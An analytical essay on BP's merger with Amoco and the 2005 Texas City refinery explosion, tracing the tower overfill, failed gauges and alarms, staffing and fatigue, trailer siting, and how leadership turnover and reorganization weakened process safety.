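# BP's merger with Amoco and the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion

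## The refinery, the merger and the investigations

On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Operators had overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a process unit. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapor ignited close to the office trailers where contractors were working.

The fullest account of the accident is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and issues recommendations but no penalties. The CSB put the financial losses at more than $1.5 billion. An order to stay indoors covered 43,000 people, and the blast damaged houses three-quarters of a mile from the refinery. BP had owned the site for a little over six years, since its merger with the American oil company Amoco. The CSB held the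 merger partly responsible, writing that poorly managed mergers, along with changes of leadership and budget cuts, "greatly increased the risk of catastrophic incidents". That is a strong claim, because the refinery was already old and dangerous when BP acquired it.

### The merger

Before the deal, British Petroleum was the world's third-largest oil company and Amoco the fifth-largest in the United States, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP-Amoco finish merger after FTC approval* (1999). The two companies announced on 11 August 1998 that they would combine through an exchange of shares. Amoco's shareholders would receive 3.97 BP shares for each of their own, Chemical Online reported that day in *BP and Amoco Will Merge in a $48-Billion Stock Swap* (1998). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews large mergers for their effect on competition, set out the terms in its complaint,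 *In the Matter of The British Petroleum Company p.l.c* (1999). BP would acquire all of Amoco's common stock for BP stock worth about $48.2 billion. BP's shareholders would hold roughly 60 percent of the combined company and Amoco's 40 percent, and it would be named BP Amoco p.l.c., later shortened to BP. BP was the buyer and the larger partner, though both sides spoke of a merger, and the new company had its headquarters in London.

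The FTC approved the deal at the end of December 1998, on condition that the companies sell 134 filling stations and nine storage terminals and let more than 1,600 independent stations change supplier. The merger closed shortly after 9 p.m. London time on 31 December. BP's chief executive, John Browne, and Amoco's chairman, Larry Fuller, claimed a record for completing a transaction of that size in 100 working days. By then the Oil & Gas Journal valued the deal at $53 billion. BP was paying in shares, so the price moved with the stock market.

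The late hour explains why some writers date the merger to 1998 and others to 1999. It legally took effect on the last evening of 1998, but the new company's American shares began trading on 4 January 1999, and everything BP did with Amoco's refineries came after that. The main text of the CSB's report puts the merger in 1999, while an appendix on the company's history gives 31 December 1998. *Arco-BP Amoco Merger Plan Gets FTC Green Light*, in the Los Angeles Times, dates it to 1998. Since 1998 was Amoco's last full year, it is the baseline for BP's changes to the refinery's budgets and staffing.

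The FTC's job is to protect competition, so its case did not address refinery safety. Its complaint alleged two violations, one over terminals that store gasoline and one over wholesale gasoline. Federal safety rules did not require BP or Amoco to assess how the merger might affect the risk of an accident at the plants that changed hands.

In 2000 BP bought the Atlantic Richfield Company (ARCO), another American oil company. The deal cost $27 billion and took a year of negotiation with the FTC, during which the two sides went to court, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP Amoco signs deal with FTC, acquires ARCO*. The Commission's objections again concerned competition, chiefly in Alaskan oil. BP had one refinery in North America in 1998, and the two deals added four more within about sixteen months. Its five refineries were Texas City; Whiting, Indiana; Toledo, Ohio; Carson, California;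 and Cherry Point, Washington. The four it acquired were large plants that other companies had built up and run by their own rules.

### The refinery and its line of command

Texas City was BP's largest refinery and the third-largest in the United States. It covered 1,200 acres about 30 miles southeast of Houston and had 29 oil refining units and four chemical units. It could make about 10 million gallons of gasoline a day, or 2.5 percent of U.S. gasoline sales. BP employed about 1,800 people there. On the day of the explosion, roughly 800 contractors were also on site for a turnaround, a planned shutdown of process units for maintenance and repair. All 15 people killed in the explosion were contractors.

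The CSB found that 23 workers had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion. Amoco owned it for about 24 of those years, so BP inherited much of this history. The total does not show how many died under each owner, or how many died in fires and explosions rather than in accidents that involved a single worker.

After the merger BP created about 120 new business units, including Texas City. Amoco's refinery manager stayed on as its first Business Unit Leader, BP's title for the top manager of a unit, who was responsible for its profit and safety. By March 2005, after several reorganizations, the line of command ran from the Business Unit Leader to a regional vice president for refining, the Group Vice President for refining, and the chief executive of Refining and Marketing, one of BP's three operating divisions. Browne, the Group Chief Executive in London, was above them,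 and the board of directors was above him.

The board let Browne run the company with few conditions related to safety. He had to consider how the health, safety and environmental consequences of his actions would affect long-term shareholder value, and employees could not substitute their own appetite for risk for the shareholders'. Browne delegated in turn. Headquarters wrote the main safety policy, *Getting Health, Safety, and the Environment Right*, in 1997, and its guide for managers listed 91 expectations. Each Business Unit Leader had to meet all of them, but the unit largely decided how.

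The policy required every Business Unit Leader to report once a year to the Group Chief Executive, John Browne. The CSB found that the refineries instead sent their reports to the staff of the Group Vice President for refining, who summarized them in one document, and that managers in Refining and Marketing then summarized that document for Browne. A board committee received a separate summary, but no director had specific responsibility for health and safety or a background in refining or process safety.

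### Process safety and personal safety

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and accidental releases at plants that handle hazardous materials. Personal safety is the prevention of injuries to individual workers, such as those from falls or vehicle accidents. Texas City had an accident of each kind within sixteen months of the March 2005 explosion. The process accident came in July 2005, when a pipe failed in another process unit and started a fire that did a reported $30 million of damage and sent 43,000 people indoors for a second time. The personal safety accident came in July 2006, when a worker died in an accident with a motorized lift. The fire killed nobody, so the death toll is a poor guide to which kind of accident has happened. Process accidents differ from personal ones in how they happen and how many people they could kill.

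Personal safety and process safety call for different work. A company can prevent many falls with harnesses, training and attention to how people behave, but preventing an explosion depends far more on plant design, equipment inspection and repair, and working alarms. Minor injuries happen often enough to count, and the injury rate is the usual measure of personal safety. Major process accidents are so rare that a plant can go for years without one while its safeguards decay, and a manager can learn very little about that decay from a falling injury rate.

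Process safety management (PSM) is the set of management systems a plant uses to control its major hazards, and U.S. law requires it. Congress called for new rules in 1990 after a series of disasters, including the 1984 toxic release at Bhopal, India, which is known to have killed several thousand people, and the 1989 explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, responded with the PSM standard, which has been in force since May 1992. Plants under the standard must put 14 elements in place (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007), including hazard analysis, operator training and preventive maintenance.

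Another of the elements is management of change, a safety review that staff must complete before they make a change. At Texas City, staff were supposed to analyze the hazards that a proposed change, such as altering a piece of equipment or moving an occupied building, might create, using a checklist if the change was minor and a fuller study if it was major. The superintendent for that part of the refinery could authorize the change once staff had dealt with any problems they found. The refinery made 1,500 to 2,000 changes a year covered by this system, or six to eight every working day, and a five-person process safety group oversaw it alongside its other duties. The federal standard applies to changes in chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but not to a new chain of command or a smaller budget.

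The CSB built its report around the last term, "organizational accident", which means a rare, severe accident with several causes that lie in decisions made at many levels of an organization. The CSB took the idea from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied how accidents happen in complex systems, and classed Texas City as an accident of this type. It also relied on an argument by Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of industrial disasters, that technical causes vary a great deal from one catastrophe to the next, while the organizational failures behind them can be very similar. On this argument, the organizational findings are the ones that other companies and industries can use.

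Almost every large company has cut budgets and reorganized at some point, so an investigator who works backwards from an explosion is bound to find such changes. An organizational cause is convincing only when the evidence ties a particular decision to a particular safeguard that failed.

### Who investigated, and what they were asked

BP's own team was the first to finish, publishing its report on the explosion on 9 December 2005. The company promised to get rid of the type of vent equipment that had released the liquid and to move trailers out of hazardous areas. An internal team can reach people and records quickly, but it has the awkward task of judging its own employer.

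Investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reached the refinery the morning after the explosion, and their investigation took two years. They interviewed 370 people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, tested instruments from the damaged unit and examined five years of computer records of its earlier startups, with help from outside specialists in fields such as blast damage and human factors. The Board described the investigation as the largest and most complex in its nine-year history, and its first to examine a company's safety culture. Besides the refinery, the investigators looked at BP's management in London and at OSHA, which was responsible for enforcing the PSM standard and fined BP $21 million after the explosion. The Board approved the final report by five votes to none on 20 March 2007.

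The CSB modeled its investigation on the 2003 inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. That inquiry traced the immediate cause to a piece of insulating foam, which struck the left wing at launch and did the damage that destroyed the shuttle on re-entry. It also examined NASA's budgets, schedules and habits, and concluded that these had contributed as much as the foam. Its members warned that when investigators stop at the broken part and the person nearest to it, the people in charge will fix the part, retrain or replace the person, and believe that they have solved the problem. The CSB therefore looked for technical and organizational causes together at Texas City, and its report on the overfilled tower discusses mergers, bonuses and reporting lines at length.

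The third body grew out of the CSB's work. In August 2005, after two more serious accidents at the refinery that summer, the CSB issued an urgent recommendation that BP commission an independent panel to examine the company's safety culture and its oversight of its American refineries. BP agreed the same day and paid for the work. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, chaired the 11-member BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), better known as the Baker Panel. The other members included a retired admiral who had directed the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, an engineering professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a union safety specialist who had worked at Amoco's chemical plant in Texas City.

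The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel examined how BP managed process safety at all five of its American refineries. Under its charter, it was not to "affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event" and was to avoid duplicating the CSB's search for the root causes of the explosion. The Panel visited the sites, conducted interviews, held public meetings, surveyed the workforce and had consultants carry out technical reviews. In January 2007 it reported significant problems at all five refineries. It judged BP by a standard of excellence well above what the law required, and acknowledged that it had concentrated on faults more than on strengths.

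Both choices suit a body whose job was to recommend improvements, but they limit what its report can prove about March 2005. The Panel also made its assessment in 2006, after BP had begun to make changes. A weakness it saw then may well have existed on the day of the explosion, but its findings alone cannot establish that. The evidence is much stronger where the CSB reached the same conclusion from documents that predate the accident, as it did about BP's reliance on injury rates.

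## How the explosion happened on 23 March 2005

The accident began in the refinery's isomerization unit, which raised the octane of gasoline ingredients by rearranging their molecules. The unit's raffinate splitter, a distillation tower 170 feet tall and 12.5 feet across, overflowed. The tower normally separated raffinate, a flammable mixture of hydrocarbons, into lighter and heavier parts.

In normal operation, pumps sent raffinate into the tower about halfway up while a furnace heated the liquid at the bottom. The lighter part boiled, rose through 70 trays and left as vapor through a pipe at the top. The heavier part collected at the bottom and flowed through an outlet valve to storage tanks. The startup procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom.

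The pipe from the top ran 148 feet down the outside of the tower to three relief valves, which open automatically when the pressure gets too high. They discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch liquid while vapor escaped up a stack into the open air. The design dated from the 1950s, and Amoco kept it when replacing the drum and stack in 1997. A flare would have burned the vapor safely, but Amoco and then BP had not adopted proposals to connect one, mainly because of cost.

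A unit like this is more dangerous during startup because operators control far more of it by hand. In 1996, Amoco studied 15 years of its own records and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startup than during normal operation.

### From the first filling to the explosion

The splitter had been shut down for maintenance since 21 February. At 2:15 a.m. on 23 March, a night-shift operator began to fill it. The procedure called for a level reading of 50 percent, but he continued until the gauge showed 99 percent. That reading should have meant about 9 feet of liquid, but the CSB later calculated that the tower held 13 feet. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at a slightly higher level but did not, and nobody noticed. The operator then halted the startup, which the procedure did not provide for, and left the refinery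 about an hour before his shift ended.

The night-shift operator who had filled the unit wrote one line in the main control room's logbook, saying that he had brought in some raffinate "to pack raff with". Packing equipment means filling it. He had worked from a smaller control room beside the unit, so the colleague who handed over to the day shift had not done the filling and could add little. The day board operator, who ran the unit from computer screens, took the entry to mean that only the tower held liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were also full. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

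Shift directors at a morning meeting understood that the splitter would not start that day because its storage tanks seemed to be full, but nobody told the crew. The board operator's colleagues outside thought an instruction concerned light raffinate, but he took it to mean that he should not send heavy raffinate to storage, and he closed the outlet valve at the base of the tower. At 9:51 a.m. the crew began pumping in more liquid, soon at about 20,000 barrels a day, and at 9:55 they lit the furnace. A faulty flow reading showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower, but the CSB concluded that nothing was leaving it.

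For the next three hours the gauge showed the level slowly falling while the tower filled. The CSB worked out the true levels afterwards:

| Time | Gauge reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The board operator was not alarmed, because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. At 12:41 p.m. the pressure rose to 33 pounds per square inch (psi) because the rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen left in the system. The crew blamed overheating at the base, which had caused high pressure in earlier startups. They vented some gas to the blowdown drum and turned down the furnace.

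By then the board operator was worried that nothing was flowing out of the tower, and he began to open the outlet valve. Heavy raffinate started to leave at 12:59 p.m., and within three minutes the outflow matched the inflow. This made things worse in the short run because the unit was built to save fuel by using the hot outgoing liquid to warm the incoming feed. The contents of the tower heated up quickly and expanded, and vapor bubbles swelled them further. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top into the pipe that should have carried only vapor.

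As the 148-foot pipe filled, the weight of the liquid raised the pressure at the bottom from about 21 psi to about 64 psi. The three relief valves, set to open at 40 to 42 psi, opened for about six minutes and released some 51,900 gallons of flammable liquid into the drum and its stack, which together could hold 22,800 gallons.

The liquid took a little over four minutes to reach the top of the stack, more than 110 feet up, and then shot out in a geyser that witnesses estimated was 20 feet high. *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007), the CSB's slides for the public meeting on its findings, reports that 7,600 gallons left through the stack in less than two minutes. Another 12,200 gallons ran into the sewer, and most of the rest stayed in the pipes and equipment. The falling liquid broke into droplets on the steelwork, evaporated and spread as a cloud of vapor. The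 burned area covered about 200,000 square feet.

The operators learned of the overflow by radio. They cut the fuel to the furnace but did not stop the feed, and they had no time to sound the emergency alarm. The cloud exploded at 1:20 p.m. According to the CSB's full report, the most likely ignition source was a diesel pickup truck left idling about 25 feet from the drum, though the cloud may also have caught fire elsewhere. Witnesses heard the truck's engine race as the vapor reached it, and one saw sparks fly from a backfire. In its slides, the CSB names the truck as the ignition source without qualification.

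### Instruments that could not show the danger

The gauge covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the tower, so even if it had worked perfectly, it could have shown only that the liquid was above its range. It was also wrongly calibrated. Technicians working from an out-of-date data sheet had set it for a liquid denser than the raffinate. The gauge sensed level through a displacer, a weight hanging in the liquid, and a denser liquid pushes up harder on the displacer. Once the displacer was submerged, the reading depended on the liquid's density rather than its height, so it fell as the raffinate warmed and became less dense.

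Two other devices should have exposed the error. The independent alarm failed because worn, misaligned parts had jammed its mechanism. The sight glass, a window on the side of the tower for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for several years. The first alarm worked, but it took its signal from the same gauge. It had been on since 3:09 a.m. and the night shift had already acknowledged it, so it gave no new warning in the afternoon. The blowdown drum's alarm had a damaged float and failed as the drum filled. Technicians usually tested it by pushing the float up with a rod, which hid the damage. The CSB thought a working alarm there might have given some people time to get away.

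Supervisors knew about several of these faults. Operators had reported the gauge and the sight glass during the shutdown, but some leaking valves had to be replaced before either could be repaired. The maintenance crew replaced the valves, but supervisors decided that there was too little time to fix the gauge and postponed the job until after the startup. On 22 March a supervisor stopped technicians who were testing the alarms, again for lack of time, and initialed the procedure to show that the tests were complete. A supervisor also signed that all control valves had been tested and worked, although one pressure control valve would not move.

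Although the instruments were wrong, the board operator could have found the problem by comparing how much liquid had gone in with how much had come out. But the control system displayed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference. BP had not trained him to do the calculation, and cuts had shrunk the training department. No device would stop the feed automatically at a high level, so preventing an overfill depended on the judgment of an operator who had false readings.

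All of this was foreseeable. In February 1994, when Amoco owned the refinery, another tower in the same unit overfilled while a faulty gauge misled the operators. A large vapor cloud escaped from the same blowdown system but did not ignite. Amoco's investigators recommended nine actions, and the company left four unfinished. In July 1994, there was an explosion at a Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales after operators pumped liquid into a tower for several hours while its outlet was shut. The British safety regulator then recommended automatic devices to prevent overfilling and control screens that show the balance of flows.

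### Eighteen earlier startups

Following the startup procedure would have prevented the explosion, as BP stressed afterward. The procedure required the outlet valve to hold the level at 50 percent automatically, but the board operator had closed the valve by hand. However, computer records show that departures from the procedure were normal.

The CSB examined all 19 startups of the splitter between April 2000 and March 2005, including the one on the day of the explosion. The liquid rose above the range of the gauge in 15 of them and stayed there for more than an hour in eight. The pressure went above its alarm setting in 14. Both the level and the pressure stayed within their limits in only one startup.

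Operators ran the tower so full to keep its level, which swung sharply during startup, from falling too low. A low level could stop the flow to the furnace, which might damage the furnace tubes and would shut down the startup. In those 19 startups, the high-level alarm went off 65 times and the low-level alarm nine times. BP's training did not cover what would happen if the tower overfilled, and its list of safe operating limits for the tower did not include a maximum level.

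The habit of filling the tower past the top of the gauge would not by itself have filled all 170 feet of it. On 23 March the outlet also stayed shut for three hours, and a crew used to losing sight of the level had no reason to find a high reading strange. Managers could have found this habit in the computer records at any time. BP had a program meant to flag operation outside set limits, but nobody had switched on its reporting feature for managers, and it had no limit for the level in this tower. Refinery managers certified the startup procedure as accurate every year.

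### A review that did not happen and people who were not there

For two years the refinery had required a formal safety review before restarting any unit after a maintenance shutdown. A technical team would check the alarms, the instruments and the crew's knowledge of the procedure, and senior managers would then authorize the startup. They also had to confirm that everyone not needed for the startup had left the unit and the units next to it. The process safety coordinator for that part of the refinery did not know that the rule applied to the splitter, so nobody carried out the review. The review was probably the best chance to prevent the deaths, since it covered both the broken instruments and the people in the trailers.

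BP's guidelines also called for experienced supervisors or technical specialists to be on hand during a startup. The day shift began with two supervisors, one with 20 years' experience of the unit and one with none. The experienced supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. because of a family emergency, and BP sent no replacement. The other was busy with a neighboring unit. Two process technicians who knew the splitter well were also working on that unit, on temporary assignments that paid more. The experienced supervisor phoned shortly after 1 p.m. to check on progress and suggested opening a bypass valve to bring the pressure down. Nobody on the call mentioned that the tower might be too full.

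The board operator was alone at the controls of three process units. BP estimated that running them in steady conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, before any startup work. Two refinery reviews, in 1999 and 2001, had recommended a second board operator for startups, but managers did not apply this to the splitter, and staffing cuts in those years had already reduced two operators' jobs to one. The one colleague who could have helped him was overseeing contractors, trying to get a replacement part and training two newcomers. The CSB concluded that neither a safety meeting of about 25 people in the control room nor the phone calls that morning had distracted the board operator, because the decisions that overfilled the tower came before the meeting.

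### Fatigue

The crew had been working 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, since the shutdown began, or in some cases since before it. The summary of the 2007 report refers to 29 or more consecutive days of work, while the CSB's digest, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), gives up to 39.

The fatigue section of the CSB's 2007 report lists how long individual operators had worked without a day off. The day board operator had worked 29 days in a row, an experienced outside operator 31, the night operator who filled the tower 33, and the day shift's lead operator 37. The digest gives a figure of 39 days but attaches no person or dates to it. The lead operator's run began on 14 February, so it comes to only 38 days even if the first day and the day of the explosion both count. The range to rely on is therefore 29 to 37 days.

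The board operator reported sleeping five to six hours a night during this period, about an hour and a half less than usual. The CSB estimated that he lost 43.5 hours of sleep over 29 days. Tired people tend to fix on one symptom and miss its cause, and the CSB saw this pattern in the crew, who kept working to lower the pressure without asking why it was rising. It called fatigue a likely contributor, which seems about right, though the sleep figures rest on the operator's own account and a rested operator would have seen the same false gauge reading. BP had no limit on consecutive working days, and the industry had no standard for it to follow. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, wrote one after the accident at the CSB's urging.

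### The trailers

Autopsies found that all 15 victims died of blunt force injuries, probably from being struck by parts of the trailers as they broke up. Twelve of the 20 people in one double-wide trailer died, and three more died in a smaller one. The contractors around the unit were there to overhaul other equipment and had no part in the startup. BP had put ten trailers on the open ground beside the unit because the site was close to their work. The nearest trailer was 121 feet from the blowdown drum.

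Refinery rules allowed trailers within 350 feet of a process unit but required a further analysis for each one. In September 2004 a team reviewed the double-wide trailer under the management-of-change procedure and correctly noted that it needed this analysis. Nobody on the team had learned to use the Amoco workbook that the analysis called for. Instead, they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and measured its distance from a nearby warehouse. Contractors moved in that November, although two safety items were still open and the unit's superintendent had never approved the change. The other nine trailers arrived in January and February 2005 with no review at all.

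The trailers might have been allowed to stay even after a proper analysis. The CSB found that Amoco's workbook and the industry guideline it was based on both underestimated how dangerous a trailer is at a given blast pressure, partly because they drew on damage to conventional buildings. The blast injured people in trailers as far as 479 feet from the drum, well beyond the distance at which the refinery's rules required an analysis. According to the CSB's digest, a later American Petroleum Institute standard bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas.

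The truck was also parked along the road beside the unit, where a map posted in the trailers prohibited parking. Nobody enforced the ban, and the traffic plan didn't cover idling engines during a startup.

The table below gives the kind of management decision that lay behind each failed barrier.

| Barrier | What happened on 23 March | Kind of management decision |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge and sight glass | False reading; glass too dirty to read | Maintenance: postponing known repairs |
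| Independent high-level alarm | Silent because of worn parts | Scheduling: cutting short the alarm checks |
| Automatic shutdown of the feed | None fitted | Design: relying on operators and procedures |
| Startup procedure | Outlet valve closed by hand | Supervision: certifying a procedure that did not match practice |
| Pre-startup safety review | Not done | Safety administration: not ensuring that staff knew when the rule applied |
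| Experienced supervisor | Left, with no replacement | Staffing: assigning qualified people elsewhere |
| Second board operator | One person ran three units | Staffing: combining jobs and not adopting a recommendation |
| Shift handover | One line in a logbook | Policy: no required form of handover |
| Rested operators | 29 to 37 days without a day off | Work scheduling: no limit on consecutive shifts |
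| Blowdown drum and stack | Too small, and open to the air | Investment: keeping an old design instead of connecting a flare |
| Distance from the hazard | Occupied trailers 121 feet from the drum | Siting: choosing convenience, with reviews incomplete or missing |
| Control of vehicles | Truck idling 25 feet from the drum | Enforcement: not applying the parking ban |

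## Turnover of site leaders and repeated reorganization

Supervisors made many of the decisions that left the splitter without working safeguards. The managers above them could have changed the habits behind those decisions, such as certifying a startup procedure that crews did not follow, but few of those managers ran the refinery for long. BP also merged the refinery into a larger complex in 2001 and separated it again in 2004.

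### Into a complex and out again

The refinery had been a separate business unit since the merger. In 2001, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), BP combined it with four nearby chemical plants to form the South Houston complex. The refinery's Business Unit Leader became director of the whole complex, and a new manager took over the refinery. The director answered to both the refining and chemicals parts of BP. One group supplied all five plants with safety staff, personnel services, computing and contract maintenance, and the process safety specialists reported to that group rather than to the plant heads. Until BP could write common standards, each plant kept the ones it had used before the merger.

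In 2001, BP also moved control of the isomerization unit from the refinery's managers to its chemicals business, which used most of the unit's products. The chemicals business ran the unit, which later exploded, for about three years.

The company had tried the same arrangement at Grangemouth in Scotland, where a large fire and two other serious incidents occurred in 2000. British regulators concluded in 2003 that the managers of the BP group and of the Grangemouth complex "did not detect and intervene early enough on deteriorating performance". By then Texas City had been part of a similar complex for two years.

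The first director left to run another BP refinery, and his replacement came from London. This change happened in 2002 according to the main text of the CSB's report, but at the end of 2001 according to an appendix. Later in 2002 the refinery's manager also left. His successor, whose title was Performance Unit Leader, did much the same job as a Business Unit Leader and reported to both the director of the complex and the vice president for refining.

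In April 2004 BP moved most of its petrochemicals business into a separate entity and dissolved the South Houston complex. It divided the shared staff and returned the isomerization unit to the refinery. The Performance Unit Leader's position was disappearing, so in June he too left to run another BP refinery. The director of the complex became Business Unit Leader of the refinery, and from January 2005, two months before the explosion, he reported only to the refining side of BP.

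The usual measure of turnover is the number of plant managers. The CSB, citing the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, reports nine since 1997, five of them from 2001 to 2003. The Panel also counted eight in the six years before its January 2007 report, an average of nine months each. Both totals include managers who ran the refinery after the explosion, so they overstate the turnover before it. The CSB's own chronology lists only four people in the top posts from 2001 to 2003, even including the directors of the complex. The Panel must have used a wider definition, perhaps one that included temporary managers.

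On either count, turnover was heaviest while the complex existed. The Panel attributed it more to BP's struggle over how to manage the refinery and the chemical plants than to the managers' performance. The man in charge on the day of the explosion had been at the site for about three years but had headed the refinery directly for only nine months.

### The Telos study

This last Business Unit Leader commissioned the study that gives the best evidence of how the changes had affected the refinery. Three workers had died there in 2004, two of them in September, when steam and hot water burned them as they opened a pipe. Late that year he hired the Telos Group, a consulting firm that specialized in safety culture, to find out the "brutal facts" about the site's leadership, management systems and behavior. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees, about 60 percent of BP's workforce at the refinery, and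 interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors, who often had to choose between keeping to a schedule and making a repair. It delivered its report on 21 January 2005.

The consultants found that the refinery rewarded meeting production targets and budgets before anything else, and that managers felt pressure to compromise safety for production. The consultants named production pressure, time pressure and understaffing as the major causes of accidents at the site. Training was inadequate. Employees attributed many errors to a lack of time to plan the job, too few staff, or supervisors who did not know the unit. Some felt blamed when they were hurt, and thought investigators settled too quickly on operator error. The consultants heard many stories of dangerous conditions that continued after workers had reported them, because managers would not shut the unit down.

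The consultants also wrote that there was "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents at Texas City," which people connected with the state of the equipment. They thought the Business Unit Leader was strongly committed to safety, but that a lack of money and staff to deal with severe hazards undermined him. Most people at the refinery took the unsafe conditions they saw every day as proof that cost cutting and production mattered more than safety. ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*, an article in a workplace safety trade magazine, adds that workers asked to rank management's priorities put "making money" first and "people" last. It names Don Parus as the manager who commissioned the survey.

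Telos reported that leadership turnover, and the creation and dismantling of the South Houston complex, had made safety very difficult to manage. When the refinery's leaders asked what made Texas City a particularly hard case, the consultants replied that they had "never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes" in so short a time. They cited the merger, BP's own turnover of managers and the difficulty of governing an integrated site. Safety initiatives had not outlasted the leaders who started them. The consultants had also never encountered such intense worry about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. Those workers thought their managers paid too much attention to seat belts and too little to the danger of an explosion. Senior people at the contracting firms, who could compare sites, described many hazards that they said other plants in the area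 did not have.

This study is unusually valuable because the consultants wrote it two months before the explosion, so hindsight cannot have shaped what they heard, and because the managers they criticized were also their clients. However, they mostly measured what people believed. They compared leadership changes at Texas City with those at their other clients, but gave no figures. The comparison is good evidence that turnover at Texas City was extreme, but weaker evidence that it made the plant more dangerous.

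### How turnover could weaken the control of hazards

The Telos consultants made the best-developed argument. They explained that managers at Texas City paid close attention to personal safety because injuries, like budgets, affected how they were judged while they were in the job. Avoiding the cost of maintaining equipment was more acceptable because the consequences might come later, when someone else was in charge.

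An invented example shows how the incentive works. Suppose replacing a corroded pipe would cost $1 million, and leaving it in place carries a 0.5 percent chance each year of a failure costing $100 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, or about $5 million over ten years, so the company should replace the pipe. But a manager who expects to leave after one year and cares only about his own term would put the work off, because it would take $1 million from a budget that his superiors check and avoid only $500,000 of expected loss during his term. A successor in the same position would do the same. A manager who expects to stay for five years would replace the pipe, because the expected loss during his term would be $2.5 million. Corrosion strengthens the incentive to delay, since the risk grows with time and more of the loss falls in later years.

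The neglect of the refinery's equipment began before the rapid turnover of site leaders, though the turnover could well have helped it continue. Maintenance spending had already been falling for most of the 1990s. Fixed costs, which do not vary with output and include pay, training and routine maintenance, then fell by 23 percent from 1998 to 1999, after BP set a target of 25 percent. The manager who made that cut was one BP had inherited from Amoco, who stayed at the site until about the end of 2001.

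People who were not about to leave also postponed repairs. In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst in another unit and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. An inspector had recommended examining the piping the year before, but nobody did. BP's investigators, who included the refinery's maintenance manager, wrote that the site had created an environment in which people "justify putting off repairs to the future", and they blamed pressure to meet the schedule and the budget. The same pressure, rather than turnover, explains why supervisors started the splitter with a faulty gauge, since they would still be working there the following week.

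Managers also take their knowledge of a plant with them when they leave. In August 2002 BP's vice president for refining asked in an email how South Houston had gotten into "such a poor state". BP staff looked for the answer by analyzing the refinery's spending over the previous ten years. The person best placed to explain had left some months earlier to run another BP refinery, so the people now responsible for Texas City had to reconstruct what he knew from budgets.

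It is harder to show that this kind of knowledge loss contributed to the explosion. The knowledge missing on 23 March was mostly about one unit: what its gauge could measure, how its tower behaved when too full, and which rules applied to its startup. A plant manager would not normally have known the first two. Repeated changes of leader do not explain why the remaining day supervisor had no experience with the unit.

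Moving the isomerization unit between businesses might have mattered more. The unit still belonged to the chemicals business when the refinery began to require safety reviews before startups. That could be why the process safety coordinator did not know that the rule covered the splitter, but this is a guess based on the dates. The team that reviewed the unit's hazards in 2003, under the chemicals business, did not consider earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, although the federal standard required it. Amoco's team had made the same omission in 1998, so that lapse began before the moves.

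The third argument, made by the Telos consultants, is that safety programs end when the managers who sponsor them leave. One case seems to support it. In the summer of 2002 the refinery's safety department started Clean Streams, a project to find liquids that drained to blowdown stacks and send them elsewhere. The isomerization unit was to be among the first to change. The refinery's manager left later that year, and in April 2003 BP cancelled the work planned for the unit. But by then the project's budget had grown from $6 million to $89 million, which is reason enough for a company short of money to cut it back.

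Between 2003 and 2004, under a single director, the refinery also took on a five-year, $150 million plan to repair its infrastructure, a set of 1,000-day goals, a project to make the refinery more competitive, and two programs to enforce safety rules. Some of these were responses to requests from BP's senior managers. The Panel found that corporate headquarters had overloaded all five of BP's American refineries with initiatives, without providing enough staff or guidance on which came first. Keeping the same plant manager for ten years would not have stopped these initiatives from headquarters.

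### Comparing the five refineries

The Panel thought the stability of plant managers mattered because BP gave them a great deal of freedom, including when safety competed with a budget or production target. It said a refinery with a strong safety management system and a strong safety culture might get through a change of manager without much harm. Where either is weak, control of hazards depends heavily on the abilities, effort and even personality of individuals, so the plant suffers more when they leave. A new manager also needs time to earn the workforce's trust, and workers may expect each one to bring different priorities.

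Many workers at Toledo also told the Panel they thought BP treated their refinery as a training ground for managers. They said each new manager had a different focus, so they never got a consistent message about process safety. Some workers at Whiting had similar concerns.

As a rough check, the table lists the number of plant managers alongside operators' answers to two questions from the Panel's workforce survey.

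| Refinery | Plant managers in six years | Operators who agreed that process safety came second to production goals in their group | Operators who disagreed that the refinery's culture encouraged people to raise process safety concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | 8 | 33% | 23% |
| Toledo | 5 | 42% | 30% |
| Whiting | 4 | 20% | 9% |
| Carson | Not among the three with frequent turnover | 21% | 8% |
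| Cherry Point | Not among the three with frequent turnover | 13% | 1% |

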